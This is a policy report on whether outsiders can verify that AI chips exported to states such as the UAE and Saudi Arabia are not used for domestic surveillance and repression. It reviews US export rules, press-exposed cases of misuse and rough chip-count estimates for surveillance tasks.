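# Verifying that exported AI compute is not used for domestic surveillance and repression

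## What would have to be verified, and who could do it?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. American companies design most of the best of these chips, and the United States controls their export. Some foreign customers are governments that monitor their citizens and punish them for dissent, or firms close to such governments. A data centre full of exported chips can be used to forecast the weather or to search a city's camera footage for one face. Verification would require someone outside the state to find out whether the chips are used for surveillance and repression, with better evidence than the state's own word.

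### The chips and the chain of parties

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes AI chips as semiconductors optimised for parallel computation, which means they do many small calculations at once. Models need this for training, which sets a model's internal numbers from data, and for inference, which applies the finished model to new inputs such as a camera frame or a phone call. A single chip does little on its own, so operators put thousands of them in a data centre, a building with the power, cooling and cabling to run them together. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. The first phase of one project in Abu Dhabi comes to one gigawatt, for around 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

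Several parties are involved before a chip does any work. A company such as Nvidia designs it, and a server maker builds it into a machine. The exporter, meaning the government that permits the sale, may require a licence. An operator runs the data centre and often rents capacity to tenants, who bring their own software. The data centre is in a host state, whose police and courts decide who may enter it.

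The server maker knows a delivery address, the operator knows which account used which machines, and the tenant knows what the job was for. Verification is harder when one party has several of these roles. A host state can be both the tenant and the owner of the operator, in which case the party under suspicion holds most of the information.

### Surveillance, repression and ordinary policing

Domestic surveillance is a state's collection and analysis of information about people on its own territory. Repression is the use of state power to punish those people for what they say, believe or organise, or to deter them from doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce office that runs export controls, linked the two in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule's list of abuses includes targeting journalists and dissidents, profiling ethnic and religious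 minorities, censorship and mass surveillance.

The tools also have lawful uses. When BIS asked for comments on controlling face recognition, companies pointed to keyless cars, airport security and criminal investigations under proper legal safeguards. Other commenters described states that use the same technology to track individuals' movements and tie their actions to biometric profiles. A police force looking for a kidnapper in station footage and another looking for the organiser of a banned march could run the same model on the same chips with the same cameras. The two searches differ in whose face is on the watch list, what the law allows and what happens to the person after a match, and the chip holds no record of most of that.

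BIS dealt with this in its 2024 proposal mainly by defining the user. The proposal would have required a licence for many goods going to "foreign-security end users", meaning bodies with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, from ministries down to municipal police. Contractors and data centres that did such work for them also counted, while ambulance and fire services did not. Officials would have judged each application by its risk of enabling abuses. The proposal covered only countries under a US arms embargo, state sponsors of terrorism and countries under a unilateral US embargo, so it would not have applied to the police of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS does not appear to have issued a final version.

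### Four questions

The task splits into four questions, and each is harder than the one before.

1. **Where is the chip?** This is a physical fact about an object. A visit and a serial number can settle it, at least for that day.
2. **Who is using it?** The operator's account records give a name. The name may belong to a front company, or to a real customer that passes its access on to somebody else.
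3. **What kind of computation is it doing?** Training differs from inference, and video analysis from text. Finding out takes either records from inside the machines or physical measurements from outside them.
4. **For what purpose?** The answer lies in whose data goes in and what officials do with the results, which may happen in a police station far from the data centre.

Answering one question does not answer the next. Suppose an inspector confirms that a thousand chips are in the right building, that an interior ministry rents them, and that they run inference on video. The ministry might still be looking for stolen cars or for people who attended an illegal prayer meeting. In practice, judgments about purpose depend heavily on who the user is, since a secret police force is more likely than a hospital to use chips for repression, but such a judgment is still a guess.

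Export controls mostly concern diversion, which is the movement of chips, or of access to them, to a party or place that the exporter did not authorise. But chips can be used for domestic repression without being diverted, at the declared location and by the customer the exporter approved.

Some parties are better placed to do the checking than others. An exporter can investigate location and identity through licence files and, if the host state admits its officers, through visits. An operator can see its customers' accounts and some of what their machines are doing. Usually, only the tenant and, eventually, the people the compute is used against know its purpose.

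### Who holds the logs and the keys

How much an outsider can learn depends heavily on access to the logs of which account used which machines and when, and to the encryption keys that unlock a tenant's stored data. Whoever administers the machines normally has the logs, but either the operator or the tenant can hold the keys.

Chavez compared four American deals in the Gulf by who owns, operates and oversees them. These deals illustrate three of the four arrangements below. The remaining arrangement is a server room that a supplier installs inside a ministry and disconnects from outside networks. The entries for logs and keys are inferred from who runs the machines, because the companies have published few of their contract terms.

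| Arrangement | Example | Who runs the machines | Who holds the logs | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company's cloud region | Microsoft's Azure cloud in buildings of the Emirati firm G42 | The foreign company | The foreign company | The foreign company or its tenant |
| Jointly run campus | Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi | G42 runs the facilities; US firms are to run the AI systems | Probably split between them | Each cloud company or its tenants |
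| Chips sold to a state-linked firm | Nvidia chips at the Saudi firm Humain | Humain | Humain | Humain or its tenants |
| Sealed system on government premises | A server room inside a ministry | The agency, perhaps with the supplier's technicians | The agency | The agency |

The Microsoft deal has the most formal oversight of the four that Chavez examined. Microsoft and G42 have a binding agreement that both governments helped shape. It set up a joint compliance committee that is meant to meet quarterly, and it provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. But it appears to cover only the environments that Microsoft operates. G42 can run other projects on other technology, and Microsoft has no logs of those.

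Responsibility is less clear on the jointly run campus. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt site that G42 builds and American companies help operate, with compute reserved for large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers. But those companies resell capacity, and the announcement does not rule out an Emirati ministry as a tenant. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners and said 200 megawatts were planned for 2026. Chavez found in October 2025 that details of how the partners would govern operations were still pending.

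Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, is to own and operate its Nvidia chips itself, starting with 18,000. Saudi officials have described the installation as a sovereign asset for training national models, for use in government, industry and academia. Chavez judges that once such a site is running, American visibility into who trains models there and why is inherently limited. Outsiders would know even less about a sealed government system, where the supplier would know only what it delivered and perhaps what it repaired.

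As of October 2025, Chavez found no effective central body in the US government that monitors how customers use American AI technology abroad. A US programme approves foreign data centres in advance, subject to audits and reports, but it does not necessarily show officials how an operator allocates its compute. Chavez also warns of "drift", in which an operator adds a few thousand chips, then more cooling, then another building. Each step looks compliant, but the whole site grows into one that no official has reviewed.

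### The American rules in 2026

On paper, US regulations require a licence for the most advanced AI chips worldwide. BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries, and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

The first came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports, from the department's emailed comments, that this limit applies to each company, for a total of 70,000, which the statement left unclear. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them.

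For the UAE, BIS then removed much of the licensing step. Its rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took effect on 10 July 2026 and lets three kinds of recipient receive advanced AI chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, though not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors.
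- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their status.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries.

Every end user in a transaction must be on the approved list, and other Emirati firms still need a licence or an approval of their own. The exemption for government agencies does not exclude police or security services.

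The main human-rights check in US export law happens only when someone applies for a licence. Under the *Crime control and detection* regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials weigh the risk of abuse when an item needs a licence for some other reason and the recipient could use it specifically to violate human rights. A copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile shows the same wording in force in February 2026. BIS's *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) adds that reviewers look at the end user, the specific end use and any safeguards, and that exporters may not ignore what they learn about a customer. Oddly, an Emirati ministry can now buy these chips without that review, while a Chinese buyer still needs a licence, even though BIS loosened its China policy too in the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

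The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its separate restrictions on particular end uses and end users, and it can put any organisation on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the parties it names. By July 2024 it had listed 103 for human-rights reasons. But BIS can list a police department for misusing AI chips only if somebody has discovered the misuse. The restriction on military end users also covers national police and intelligence bodies, but only in a few countries, which BIS slides list as Belarus, Russia, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

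The July rule also made UAE agencies eligible, under conditions, for goods other than chips that BIS restricts for crime-control reasons. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), reads the change as also making government bodies eligible for network-surveillance tools under a separate exception, which BIS did not highlight.

### Conditions on diversion, and on use at home

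The published conditions are almost entirely about keeping American technology away from outsiders, especially China. The 2025 campus announcement promises controlled access, better customer checks and measures against diversion. Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers export law, security standards and safeguards against diversion, and Microsoft has said that G42's customer checks would exclude Chinese entities. Chavez expected licences for the larger Gulf shipments to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require logging, audits and American inspection rights. Logs and inspections could in principle also help detect repression, but inspectors assigned to look for Chinese users would have no reason to investigate whom the interior ministry is monitoring.

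Even those conditions have weakened in the UAE. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions the Commerce Department imposed on earlier shipments, which leaves the US government with less visibility and legal authority. The July rule applies only to the UAE, so Humain gained nothing from it.

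None of these published terms forbids using the chips against the host state's own population. The unpublished requirements of November 2025 might, though the department described them only as security and reporting requirements. The omission is hard to attribute to ignorance, since a commentary in Lawfare had warned of the UAE's record of using technology to spy on its citizens before the campus deal. It also leaves verifiers with no promise about domestic use to hold customers to. Chavez had proposed that Washington sort customers partly by intended use and treat mass surveillance as potentially unacceptable. BIS did not include such a test in the July rule. It assesses new Emirati applicants on US national security and foreign policy interests, including their compliance record, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

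## How has misuse of exported computing come to light so far?

No published export condition forbids domestic repression, so officials have had little reason to look for it. Most of what outsiders know comes from reporters, who exposed all three of the best-documented cases. In one, an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly kept an archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In another, police in Xinjiang, China, used Intel and Nvidia chips to analyse surveillance data. In the third, many American companies' products went to Chinese police over more than a decade.

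### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals-intelligence agency, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. It recorded Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, a population under occupation, so the case closely parallels domestic surveillance but is not an instance of it. Microsoft exported a service rather than chips, since the machines were mostly in the Netherlands, with some in Ireland. The case was otherwise similar in that a security agency rented computing from a foreign company that ran the machines, and the people being recorded had no say.

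The fullest account is The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, published on 6 August 2025 after a joint investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. In late 2021 the commander of Israel's Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving secret intelligence material into the Azure cloud. The unit had concluded that the military's own servers lacked the storage and computing power to handle a whole population's calls. The new system began working in 2022. It typically kept calls for about a month, or longer when officers wanted, so they could listen to the past calls of someone who had only just attracted their interest. Previously, officers had to choose a target before they could intercept that person's calls.

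Three sources from the unit told the reporters that the system had helped prepare airstrikes. Others said colleagues claimed to have used the stored calls to blackmail people or to justify detaining them. Several insisted that the system had also prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

Different people at Microsoft knew different amounts at the time of the sale. A spokesperson said the company had "no information" about the kind of data the unit stored. Sariel spoke to Nadella of "sensitive workloads" and does not appear to have mentioned phone calls. Microsoft said Nadella joined only the last ten minutes of the meeting and that nobody discussed the content of the data. But according to internal records that The Guardian saw, Nadella suggested starting with certain workloads and gradually moving towards 70% of the unit's data.

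People lower down in Microsoft knew more. Leaked documents suggest that its engineers understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some staff in Israel, including former members of Unit 8200, appear to have known what the unit wanted the project to achieve. In early 2022 engineers from both organisations were in daily contact about the system's security, and Microsoft's engineers were told not to mention the unit by name. So some Microsoft staff probably had the relevant knowledge, but perhaps not those who enforced its terms of service.

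Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of its systems, according to reporting by the Israeli newspaper Globes cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and several managers from its governance division reportedly left too.

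#### The first review

In January 2025, months before the August article, the Guardian and others revealed how much Israel relied on Microsoft technology during the war in Gaza. In February the Associated Press (AP) reported, based on internal Microsoft data, that several Azure subscriptions belonged to Unit 8200. AP also reported, according to its later story in SecurityWeek, that the Israeli military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate calls and texts gathered through mass surveillance, and then checked the results against its own targeting systems. The military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to AP's account in Fortune.

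On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) responded that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The company had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, and between them they had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents.

Microsoft acknowledged in its statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Neither limit explains the result, because by the Guardian's account the archive was on Microsoft's own servers, in the part of the ministry's computing that Microsoft was best placed to examine.

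#### The second review

The Guardian's reporters obtained leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed 11 sources from the company and from Israeli military intelligence. The documents indicated that by July 2025 the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not establish whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later put the archive of calls alone at up to 8,000 terabytes.

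After publication, the Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and had not done so. On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to examine what it called "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. These findings are hard to reconcile with the military's denial. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions to storage and AI services for one unit in the ministry.

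Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the customer's files because Microsoft had promised not to access customers' content in this type of investigation. That is a policy limit, separate from the technical limits on what an operator can see. Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that "we could not access".

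Microsoft has confirmed only part of the Guardian's account. Its records showed that the ministry bought a lot of storage in a particular country and used AI services. These records apparently fitted the account well enough for the company to act, but the evidence that the storage held ordinary people's phone calls still comes from the leaked files and the intelligence officers. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, did not change the findings.

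The two reviews reached opposite conclusions, although Microsoft described no new access to the ministry's data between them. This may be partly because the first examined harm in Gaza, while the second had a named unit, a type of data and a country to check. But the first review also cleared the ministry of breaking the terms of service, and AP had already published the link between the subscriptions and Unit 8200. A company can hold the records it needs and still miss misuse if nobody tells it what to look for or if it does not search thoroughly.

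#### Where the data went

Microsoft cut off the services 50 days after the Guardian's article, and by then the unit seems to have moved the archive. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of a Guardian report, cites sources who said the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Amazon did not answer the Guardian's question about whether it knew of the plan. An Amazon spokesperson said only that the company respected its customers' privacy, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It is unclear whether the archive reached Amazon.

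The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* reports that, according to Israeli military officials, the unit had backed everything up and lost nothing. A court case in the United States casts some doubt on this. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attack. The Yeshiva World's *Microsoft Cloud Restrictions Complicate U.S. Case Against October 7 Suspect* reports that a Shin Bet representative told the FBI in a document that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025, because Microsoft had blocked them. Either the backup was incomplete or the Shin Bet's originals were not part of it. So the cut-off had some practical effect, though probably not on most of the archive.

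Microsoft kept much of its other business with the ministry, including Office and Windows licences. Globes reported in 2026 that defence units had already moved large parts of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Those two companies hold the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Project Nimbus, and agreed under it to build data centres in Israel to keep government and security data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. In November 2026 Al Jazeera described reports that the Israeli military had uploaded millions of images of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud. The article, reprinted by Dominican Republic Post as *How Silicon Valley became central to Israel’s war on Palestinians* (2026), cites a Palestinian digital-rights advocate who put the number at 3.5 million. These images are separate from the phone calls, but the reports suggest that losing one American operator did not stop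 the military from using another for surveillance data.

### The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center

The Urumqi centre is more relevant because it involves chips, a state's own citizens and a data centre on that state's territory. Urumqi is the capital of Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. In November 2020, Paul Mozur and Don Clark of the New York Times reported in *China's Surveillance State Sucks Up Data. U.S. Tech Is Key to Sorting It* that the centre's computers searched camera footage for faces and patterns of behaviour, tracked cars and monitored phones. Intel and Nvidia chips had powered the centre since it opened in 2016.

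Both companies said they had been unaware of what they called misuse. Neither ran the machines, and Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, was the intermediary between them and the police. The chipmakers therefore had no tenant accounts to inspect and no service to monitor. Yet by 2019 newer American chips had helped put the complex on the public list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and reports of mass detention in Xinjiang were already widespread. A supplier checking for misuse could have asked why Urumqi needed such a machine.

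The reporters brought the centre's American chips to wide attention about four years after it opened, without needing access to the machines. Little changed for the centre afterwards. The US government had already put Sugon on its Entity List in June 2019, but it cited military uses of the company's computers, not policing in Xinjiang. Nvidia said that Sugon had not been a significant customer since then. Intel said it would stop or restrict business with any customer it found using its products to violate human rights. In December 2020 two members of Congress, Marco Rubio and James McGovern, wrote to both chipmakers to ask about the sales.

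There was no reported transfer of data to another provider, and none was needed because Intel and Nvidia had sold their chips outright. They could not cut off access the way Microsoft could by switching off a subscription. The Entity List could make replacements harder to buy, but the installed machines would keep running.

### American technology in Chinese policing

In September 2025, AP published *Silicon Valley enabled brutal mass detention and surveillance in China, internal documents show*, an investigation by Dake Kang and Yael Grauer. Their evidence included tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company, confidential corporate and government documents, thousands of procurement records, and the American companies' Chinese-language marketing. The investigation covers products well beyond AI chips, including databases, storage, analysis software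 and cameras.

Marketing materials are evidence of what suppliers knew. AP found American companies advertising to Chinese police in the authorities' own vocabulary, such as "key persons" for people the police want to watch and "stability maintenance" for suppressing unrest. Suppliers that advertised this way can't easily claim they were unaware of the general purpose, though they didn't all necessarily know what happened to particular people.

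The link between supplier and misuse was sometimes less direct. In 2009 IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor on the design of a national policing system. AP also traced software that police used in Xinjiang to Landasoft, a Chinese company. Landasoft had once been an IBM agent and sold a product modelled on IBM's analysis program, i2. IBM told AP that it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, that it did not know of anyone abusing its older systems today, and that any such misuse was outside its control.

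Nvidia said that it does not make surveillance systems or software and does not work with police in China. Other companies generally replied that they had complied with export law. That may well be true, but a legal sale can still lead to repression. AP reported in an October 2025 follow-up that US administrations of both parties had repeatedly allowed such sales and sometimes helped them go through.

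AP's account led to no cut-off like Microsoft's and no reported move of data to a new provider. The police already had much of the equipment and software, and Chinese companies had learned to make substitutes. Reporters and researchers had exposed parts of this history earlier, but 16 years passed between IBM's work on the policing system and AP's full reconstruction.

### Leaks and suppliers' monitoring

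| Case | Start of the use or sale | Main press investigation | Gap | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 on Azure | 2022 | August 2025 | About 3 years | Leaked company files and 11 insiders |
| Urumqi centre | 2016 | November 2020 | About 4 years | Information about the complex and its machines |
| American technology in Chinese policing | 2009, for IBM's design work | September 2025 | Up to 16 years | Leaked emails, procurement records, marketing |

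Suppliers' routine monitoring exposed none of these cases. That is unsurprising for the chipmakers, which had no continuing view of their products. But Microsoft ran the servers, billed for the storage and had engineers in daily contact with the customer, and by its own account, it still learned of the alleged mass surveillance from a newspaper.

Motive may matter as much as visibility in exposing misuse. According to the leaked files, Microsoft executives expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. A company in that position has good reason not to press a customer about its audio files. Reporters had no such contract to lose, and their sources could describe whose calls the unit kept and what officers did with them, which could not be learned from the records.

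Leaks, however, have the serious drawback of warning the customer. Unit 8200 apparently moved its archive while Microsoft was still deciding whether to investigate. A willing operator that found misuse on its own could preserve its records and suspend the account before anyone outside knew. Reporters also cannot compel answers, and they depend on somebody taking a risk. Leaks and company records work best together. In the Microsoft case, the company learned from the leak where to look, and its records then supported part of the story.

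Microsoft seems to expect that the next warning will also come from a person. Its final report lists five reforms: stricter review before signing national-security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, periodic review of its policies, more guidance for staff, and a new channel through which employees can raise concerns, anonymously if they wish. The channel lets employees go to Microsoft before going to a newspaper. None of the reforms involves new monitoring of what customers run.

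### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Three cases cannot show how common misuse is or how it is usually found, because a case becomes known only if somebody can find out about it and is free to talk. Those conditions vary greatly between countries. Israeli intelligence officers spoke to journalists about a secret programme, and Israeli outlets took part in the investigation. Chinese agencies published procurement notices, and a surveillance company's emails leaked. A reporter would have much less to find if an interior ministry kept its servers in a small sealed room, with only a few cleared technicians, in a country with no independent press.

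Misuse is also more likely to come to light when it involves a well-known company. Editors are more interested in Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM than in an obscure reseller, and large American companies have thousands of employees who might object to a contract. Governments also investigate diversion. The US government, for example, has looked into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, diverted them to China. There is no comparable enforcement effort against domestic repression by approved customers.

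The sample may also be unfair to suppliers. A cloud company that noticed something suspicious and quietly refused to renew a contract would have little reason to announce it, so the case would never appear in a list like this one. Monitoring could therefore work better than the public record suggests, although nobody outside the companies can check.

The bias in the delays is easier to predict, because the typical time to discovery is probably longer than these cases suggest. The gaps of three, four and sixteen years come only from cases that somebody eventually found. Misuse that began in 2018 and remains secret has no end date, so it can't be included in an average. The Azure case also took about three years under fairly favourable conditions, since a foreign operator held the business records, insiders were willing to talk and the data centres were in the European Union. Most of those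 advantages would be missing at a site such as Humain's in Saudi Arabia, where a state-owned company is to run the chips itself.

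## How much computing does state surveillance need?

A site like Humain's may hold tens of thousands of chips. Published speed measurements suggest that most kinds of surveillance need only a small fraction of them, with video the main exception. If surveillance needed most of the chips, an outsider might notice it from its scale alone.

### From the camera to the officer

Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes the case of Lao Duan, a Chinese man blacklisted because he had lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's cameras recognised his face at a major junction, and a nearby billboard displayed his name, his ID number and a message that he was untrustworthy. A system like this has to collect data, obtain a model, turn recordings into searchable records, search them and alert somebody.

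Collection takes cameras, phone taps, storage and network cables, but hardly any AI chips.

The state also rarely has to train a model from scratch. Nvidia's *Performance* page for its video software lists ready-made models for spotting people and vehicles, which customers can retrain. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had compared 86 speech-recognition systems by March 2026, of which 74 were open source. Adapting a model to a local dialect or police slang takes data-centre chips, but not many. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each of the model's internal numbers and each token (a word or part of one). Adapting a model of 7 billion numbers on a billion tokens would then take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, could do that in about half a day at 40% of their peak speed.

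Most of the computing goes into turning recordings into searchable records, because software has to process every call or video frame. It transcribes speech into text. To make faces searchable, *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a city surveillance system, uses one network to find the faces in a frame and another to turn each face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Photographs of the same person should produce similar lists.

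This step can run in a data centre or close to the camera. In NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance* tests, a small Jetson Orin NX board ran an object detector on 21 to 24 frames a second from one camera, so it can keep up with a 30-frame-a-second camera by analysing every other frame. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) describes a prototype that unlocks doors by recognising faces. A laptop needed about a third of a second to find and encode one face, and a frame with 100 faces would take 24 seconds. Small processors are therefore fast enough to process faces at a doorway, but too slow for the crowd at a demonstration.

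To search, the software compares a new embedding with the stored ones and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more of the wanted people but also misidentifies more people who aren't wanted. The door prototype compared one face with a million stored faces in 0.3 seconds, so a modest database doesn't need data-centre chips.

Sending an alert to an officer's screen takes almost no computing. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system that flags anyone not authorised to be in a camera's zone and runs face recognition on the same chip as several other video models. Some systems check alerts before passing them on. In NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Performance* tests, a detector that needs little computing processed up to 60 video streams, and a larger model examined only the possible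 alerts.

### Phone calls

The Guardian's headline about Unit 8200 gives a figure of a million calls an hour. If a state records that many calls and they last three minutes on average, it collects 50,000 hours of audio every hour. If one chip transcribes speech 200 times faster than people speak, the state needs 50,000 ÷ 200 = 250 chips to keep up.

The figure of 200 times real time comes from Srivastav and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo on one A100 using English clips that mostly lasted under 30 seconds. On longer recordings, which are more like phone calls, the same model ran at 148 times real time, which raises the estimate to about 340 chips.

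The choice of model matters more. Nvidia's Parakeet v3 covers 25 languages and ran at 1,000 times real time on long English recordings, so 50 chips would be enough. A large Meta model that covers 1,676 languages ran at only about 21 times real time on a test in five European languages, so it would need about 2,400 chips. A state whose citizens speak a language that few models cover might have to use something like the Meta model or adapt a faster one. Varying the assumed speed by a factor of ten in each direction gives a range of 25 to 2,500 chips, close to the spread among existing models.

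These counts are for A100s, and a state using newer chips should need fewer. It could also transcribe daytime calls overnight instead of buying enough chips for the busiest hour. Even a large backlog is manageable. The Israeli military reportedly held the equivalent of 200 million hours of audio on Azure. At 200 times real time, 250 chips could transcribe that much in five and a half months, and 35,000 chips could do it in a little over a day.

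### Cameras

For video, the number of chips needed is the number of cameras divided by the number of streams one chip can handle. According to NVIDIA, a GB200 chip running one model that detects and tracks objects can process 1,529 frames a second, enough for about 50 cameras that each send 30 frames a second. A city with 100,000 such cameras would need about 2,000 chips.

Heavier models require many more chips. In the NVIDIA tests that included the Jetson board, one chip handled 50, 11 or 6 streams depending on the model, and at 6 streams per chip the city would need nearly 17,000 chips. These models detect people and objects but do not identify anyone. Face recognition takes additional computing for every face, although a system that tracks people between frames can encode each person once instead of 30 times a second.

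A vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, could look for things that no one has trained a detector to find, such as a protest banner. In NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* tests, one chip, apparently an H100, processed 51 live streams when the model only had to answer yes or no, and 33 when it wrote a short caption. At those rates, 100,000 cameras would need about 2,000 chips for yes-or-no answers or 3,000 for captions. The yes-or-no version needs no more computing than ordinary object detection, partly because the model processed only eight small frames a second in these tests.

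Allowing a tenfold margin either way, video analysis would take 200 to 20,000 chips. The low end is realistic if the state analyses three frames a second instead of 30, provided that decoding the video doesn't become the bottleneck. A state with a million cameras would be at the high end. China has more than 600 million cameras, according to Schneier on Security, and analysing all their footage at 50 streams per chip would take 12 million chips. A country on that scale would have to sample frames, do much of the analysis at the camera or leave most footage unanalysed.

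Prices give a rough check. In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that having a model view all 100 million American security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumed one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, which comes to about $315 per camera a year, or $32 million for the city of 100,000 cameras. In 2025 the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, estimated that analysing streamed video cost roughly 10 cents an hour, or nearly $900 per camera a year. A rich state could afford either price for its capital city.

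### Searching faces

A database of ten million faces, with 512 numbers per face and two bytes per number, takes up about 10 gigabytes. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold it easily. A hundred million faces would need two such chips, and one million would fit on a laptop. *City Sentinel* uses four bytes per number, which doubles these sizes, but even the largest of these databases would still fit on a few chips.

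One chip is also fast enough to search for a match when an officer uploads a photograph. ROC (2025), an American face-recognition company, reports that its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware in a US government test. In *Robota-Embed* (2026), an A100 took 25 milliseconds to compare one item with ten million others, a similar search but on robotics data.

Searching for every passer-by takes more computing. Suppose that each of the 100,000 cameras picks up one new face a second. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng et al., 2026) describes LinkedIn's search system, in which one H200 chip handled more than 500 searches a second across 35 million profiles. At that rate, the city would need up to 200 chips. But a state looking for particular people can compare passers-by with a short watch list. The door prototype took three milliseconds to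 check a face against 10,000 others, so small processors near the cameras could make those comparisons.

### Reading messages

A state could use a language model to search private messages for meaning as well as keywords, but the computing needs of this method are the hardest to estimate. If ten million people each send 50 messages a day, and the model processes 200 tokens per message, including its instructions and a brief verdict, the total is 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.16 million a second. All three inputs are guesses, and encryption would put many messages out of the state's reach.

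NVIDIA reported in April 2026 that a GB300 chip running DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, produced 9,821 tokens a second in an industry benchmark. At that speed the state would need about 120 chips. Lambda, a cloud company, got about 15,000 tokens a second per chip from a smaller open model, GPT-OSS 120B, which would reduce the number to 77. The state would need about 4,300 chips to run Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that produced 271 tokens a second per chip.

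The number of chips needed also depends on how much the model writes. DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1,200 chips if it reasoned at length and used 2,000 tokens per message instead of 200, and about 12,000 if there were also ten times as many messages. A state could avoid most of this computing by running a keyword filter first. If the filter passed on 1% of the original 500 million messages, about a dozen chips could handle them even with the long reasoning.

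### Compared with a 35,000-chip delivery

The table compares the estimates with the Commerce Department's limit of 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. Except for face search, each range runs from one-tenth of the central estimate to ten times the central estimate.

| Task | Central assumptions | Chips | Range | Central estimate as share of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing calls | 1 million three-minute calls an hour; 200 times real time | 250 | 25 to 2,500 | 0.7% |
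| Analysing video | 100,000 cameras; 50 streams per chip | 2,000 | 200 to 20,000 | 5.7% |
| Searching faces on request | 10 million faces | 1 | 1 to 2, for 1 to 100 million faces | Under 0.01% |
| Reading messages | 500 million a day; 200 tokens each | 120 | 12 to 1,200 | 0.3% |

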